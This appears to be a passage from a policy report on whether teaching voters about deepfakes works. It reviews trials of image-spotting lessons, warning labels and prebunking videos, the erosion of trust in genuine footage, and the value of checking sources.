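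Public education was a small part of the companies' own plans too. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared their announcements in June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were both using Democracy Works for voting information, and Google was linking to official sources. OpenAI had also released a tool for checking whether an image carried certain marks of AI generation. Meta's statement covered labels, rules against interference and account security. Bernard found nothing new from Microsoft, though the company announced the return of "Check, Recheck, Vote" three months later. He also noted that Gemini's "double-check" feature, which Google had described to Warner in 2024 as a way to give users context, seemed to be gone. On election day, *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (Newton, 2026) reported on another kind of effort by the leading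 AI developers.

Chatbots often could not help voters check a suspicious image. The Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026, with follow-up tests in October. Ahmed (2026) reported in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

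## Does teaching people about deepfakes work?

Short lessons can help people catch more fakes, but the gains are usually modest, and some kinds of teaching also make people doubt genuine footage. The companies' own figures for 2024 count showings, views and clicks, so they don't measure either effect. Moonshot, Google's partner in its EU prebunking campaign, did publish test results. According to its report *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe*, the videos reached over 120 million people, and viewers did 1.53% better than non-viewers at recognising a manipulation tactic. Moonshot estimated from this that about 1.5 million people had improved, or roughly one in 80 of those reached.

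A good test of a lesson about deepfakes needs a comparison group that did not receive the lesson, a mix of fake and genuine clips, and a retest some weeks later, but few experiments have all three. Without genuine clips, a person who calls everything fake would get full marks. The retest matters because a voter may see the lesson in May and the deepfake in November.

### Training people to spot fakes

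In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short lessons or to no lesson, then asked them to judge whether 15 images were real. Ten of the images were AI-made. People without a lesson caught 61% of the fakes. Those who read a list of common flaws, such as extra fingers, glossy skin, garbled text and impossible shadows, caught 69%. Those who saw the same list with example pictures caught 74%.

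The other three lessons made no significant difference. They were a timed game, an explanation of how image generators work, and a practice round in which people guessed whether ten images were real and learned the answer after each guess. Of the five lessons, the practice round most resembles Microsoft's "Real or Not?" quiz. People who did it then caught 60% of the fakes, slightly fewer than people who had no practice.

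Two weeks later, the illustrated lesson's lead had shrunk from 13 percentage points to five and was no longer statistically significant. Geissler and colleagues also wrote that their lessons maintained trust in real images, but their data don't establish this. After the illustrated lesson, people recognised 80% of genuine images, compared with 84% in the group without a lesson. Given the margin of error, the true effect could range from a gain of about one point to a loss of about nine.

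AI-made faces are harder to spot. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested a five-minute training session that pointed out flaws such as a misplaced tooth or an odd hairline. Untrained people caught 31% of the fake faces, and a separate trained group caught 51%. But the trained group was no better than chance at telling fake faces from real ones, because it also called many real faces fake. Only "super-recognisers", people exceptionally good at recognising faces, beat chance after training. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a trial with 184 participants, the trained group scored only 2.79 points higher than the untrained one, and training made people worse at recognising real faces.

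All three trials used still images. The fake Biden call in New Hampshire was audio, so learning to check teeth and shadows would not help people detect it. However, a researcher reported in The Conway Daily Sun that written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot fake video and audio of politicians.

### Warnings on a particular clip

Many viewers are still influenced by a deepfake even when a platform labels it as fake and they don't have to spot it themselves. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 673 people in total. In the second, participants watched a deepfake of a fictional official admitting he took a bribe. Without a warning, 87% judged him guilty because of the video. Among those who first read that this specific video was a deepfake, 47%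 still did. When background noise hid the confession, 10% did.

Some of these people may have ignored the warning, but that does not explain the whole effect. Of the 52 people in the first experiment who read the warning and agreed that the video was fake, 28 still relied on the video to conclude that the official was guilty. The groups were small, though, and the official was fictional. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have treated the video as part of the story they had to judge.

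*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, from August 2026, also reports that a warning had only a modest effect, even though it appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds before the video. Labels in real campaigns can be much easier to miss. In 2026 the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a deepfake of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, with the words "AI Generated" in tiny letters in a bottom corner, according to The American Prospect's *American politics inundated with AI deepfakes* (2026). PsyPost described experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which media literacy warnings had almost no effect, while fact-checks given afterwards reduced belief in political deepfakes but did not undo the damage to the politician's reputation.

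### Prebunking videos

Prebunking has had much larger trials. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran two short videos as YouTube advertisements in the United States. One explained emotional language, and the other false dichotomies, which present only two choices when there are more. Nearly a million people watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some of them answered one question about which manipulation technique a headline contained, as did a similar group who had not seen the videos.

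Across 22,632 answers, the videos improved recognition by about 5% on average. The effect measured 0.09 on a standard scale, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest effect worth having. At about five cents a view, even a small effect may be good value. However, every headline in the YouTube test was manipulative, so the researchers could not tell whether viewers had also become warier of honest ones. Their laboratory studies included neutral posts, and viewers in those studies generally got better at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones.

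Google's EU campaign in 2024 applied the same method to three tactics: scapegoating, discrediting opponents and taking material out of context. The 1.53% improvement is an average from one-question YouTube surveys taken within 48 hours of viewing. Moonshot found no effect for one of the three videos in Germany and two of the three in Poland.

After the elections, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues tested the videos more thoroughly on 19,735 people aged 45 and over (*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, 2026). A comparison group watched highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. Everyone then judged manipulative and honest posts. Those who had watched a prebunking video were better at telling them apart, but the effects were small, about 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations. Moonshot also reported that the scapegoating video improved judgement by 3.7% among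 highly educated people but by only 0.6% among people with little education. Biddlestone and colleagues disclosed that Google's Jigsaw funded the research. Jigsaw also employed at least one of them.

This is good evidence that the campaign taught some people something, but neither test measured whether they could spot a deepfake. A voter who learned to recognise scapegoating could still believe a cloned voice. The video on missing context did cover AI-generated content, as one example of that tactic.

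A later trial had a far larger effect. For *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed a 19-second video to 375,597 Instagram users in Britain. They found that viewers were 21 percentage points better than the comparison group at identifying manipulation in a headline, and that the effect lasted five months. But the result is based on 806 quiz answers, and people who take a quiz on Instagram may be unusually interested in the subject. Jigsaw also paid for this study.

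In all these trials, a question prompted people to look for manipulation, which doesn't happen when a voter scrolls through a feed. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) mixed manipulative posts with other content in a simulated feed, so participants had to apply the lesson unprompted. They found that the lesson helped much less. This test was also artificial, but the task was closer to what a voter has to do.

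### The cost to genuine footage

The main objection to educating people about deepfakes is that they may simply start calling more things fake. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that a general warning had this effect. They placed a notice above a political video telling viewers that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said.

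In the first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched either a genuine recording or a deepfake of an actor playing a politician. The notice raised people's belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the genuine recording. The second experiment used a real 2002 clip in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Among 1,925 people, the notice raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. It also reduced by 14 percentage points the share who correctly believed that Romney had once supported access to abortion.

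Ternovski and colleagues cautioned against extending this result to every kind of teaching. Their notice was alarming, appeared directly above the clip, and gave people no way to check anything. Clark and Lewandowsky later found that a general warning about deepfakes weakened the influence of a genuine confession, even though it did not significantly change whether viewers thought the video was fake. They recommend avoiding such warnings altogether. The EU prebunking videos, by contrast, made people better at telling manipulative posts from honest ones. This may be because the videos taught people what to look for, while the warnings only told them that fakes exist. However, specific tips do not always help, as the 184-person face trial showed.

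Politicians can exploit this doubt by calling genuine recordings deepfakes, and the benefit they gain is called the liar's dividend. A candidate only has to make enough supporters unsure, not prove the claim. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, reported evidence from several studies that politicians can gain support by falsely calling real scandals fake. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the share of viewers who judged the official guilty because of the genuine bribery video fell from 90% to 66% when the researchers falsely told them it was a deepfake.

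People are more likely to doubt a scandal that reflects badly on their own party, whatever the evidence, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. In January 2021, some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that the video in which he conceded the election was a deepfake, although Trump had posted it himself.

Even a small loss of trust in genuine clips matters when fakes are rare. In an invented example, a voter sees 1,000 political clips, of which 10 are fake. Training raises the voter's detection of fakes from 50% to 60%, but lowers belief in genuine clips from 90% to 85%. The voter therefore detects one more fake but disbelieves about 50 more genuine clips.

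| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught, out of 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Genuine clips doubted, out of 990 | 99 | About 149 |
| Share of doubted clips that are really fake | 4.8% | 3.9% |

The voter catches one more fake and doubts roughly 50 more genuine clips. In a test like Geissler's, with ten fakes and five genuine images, the same training would look like a success, because participants would on average catch one more fake and doubt only 0.25 more genuine images. The training may still be worthwhile if the extra fake is a convincing one on the eve of a vote, but most clips that voters see are not convincing, last-minute fakes.

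### Checking the source instead of the picture

Teaching can avoid this trade-off if it helps people find out whether a clip is real or fake. Practice should include genuine clips, so that people learn when to believe as well as when to doubt. It should also teach them to check where a clip came from. They can look up who posted it first, see whether reliable news outlets report the same event (a technique called lateral reading), or use a reverse image search to find earlier copies of a picture. Unlike a warning, these checks can confirm that a clip is genuine.

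They should also stay useful for longer than lessons about visible flaws. Gray and colleagues note that their training works only if the images contain flaws, and newer generators leave fewer. Untrained super-recognisers did better than chance at spotting faces from an older generator in an earlier study, but not at spotting faces from the newer one that Gray and colleagues used. An outdated lesson may even do harm, since a voter who has learned that fakes have malformed hands may take normal hands as proof that a picture is real.

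Checking sources takes time and effort, and people must repeat it for every suspicious image, as Geissler and colleagues point out. Research on lateral reading has also dealt largely with written misinformation. And a check may find nothing if a fake appears just before an election, as in Slovakia, and reporters have not yet investigated it. Still, Microsoft's advice to find trusted sources and pause before sharing probably had more lasting value than its quiz.

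### Did the teaching protect voters?

If Commitment 8 is read as promising an outcome, the companies met it only if people became better able to protect themselves. Of the companies' 2024 programmes, only Google's EU campaign appears to have published results from a test with a comparison group. Those results suggest that people became slightly better at recognising common manipulation tactics, which was part of the commitment's purpose, but they do not show that anyone became better at dealing with election deepfakes.

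Microsoft and TikTok published no comparable test of their campaigns, though running one need not have been difficult. Moonshot used a survey tool that YouTube offers its advertisers to ask the same single question of people who had seen a video and people who had not.
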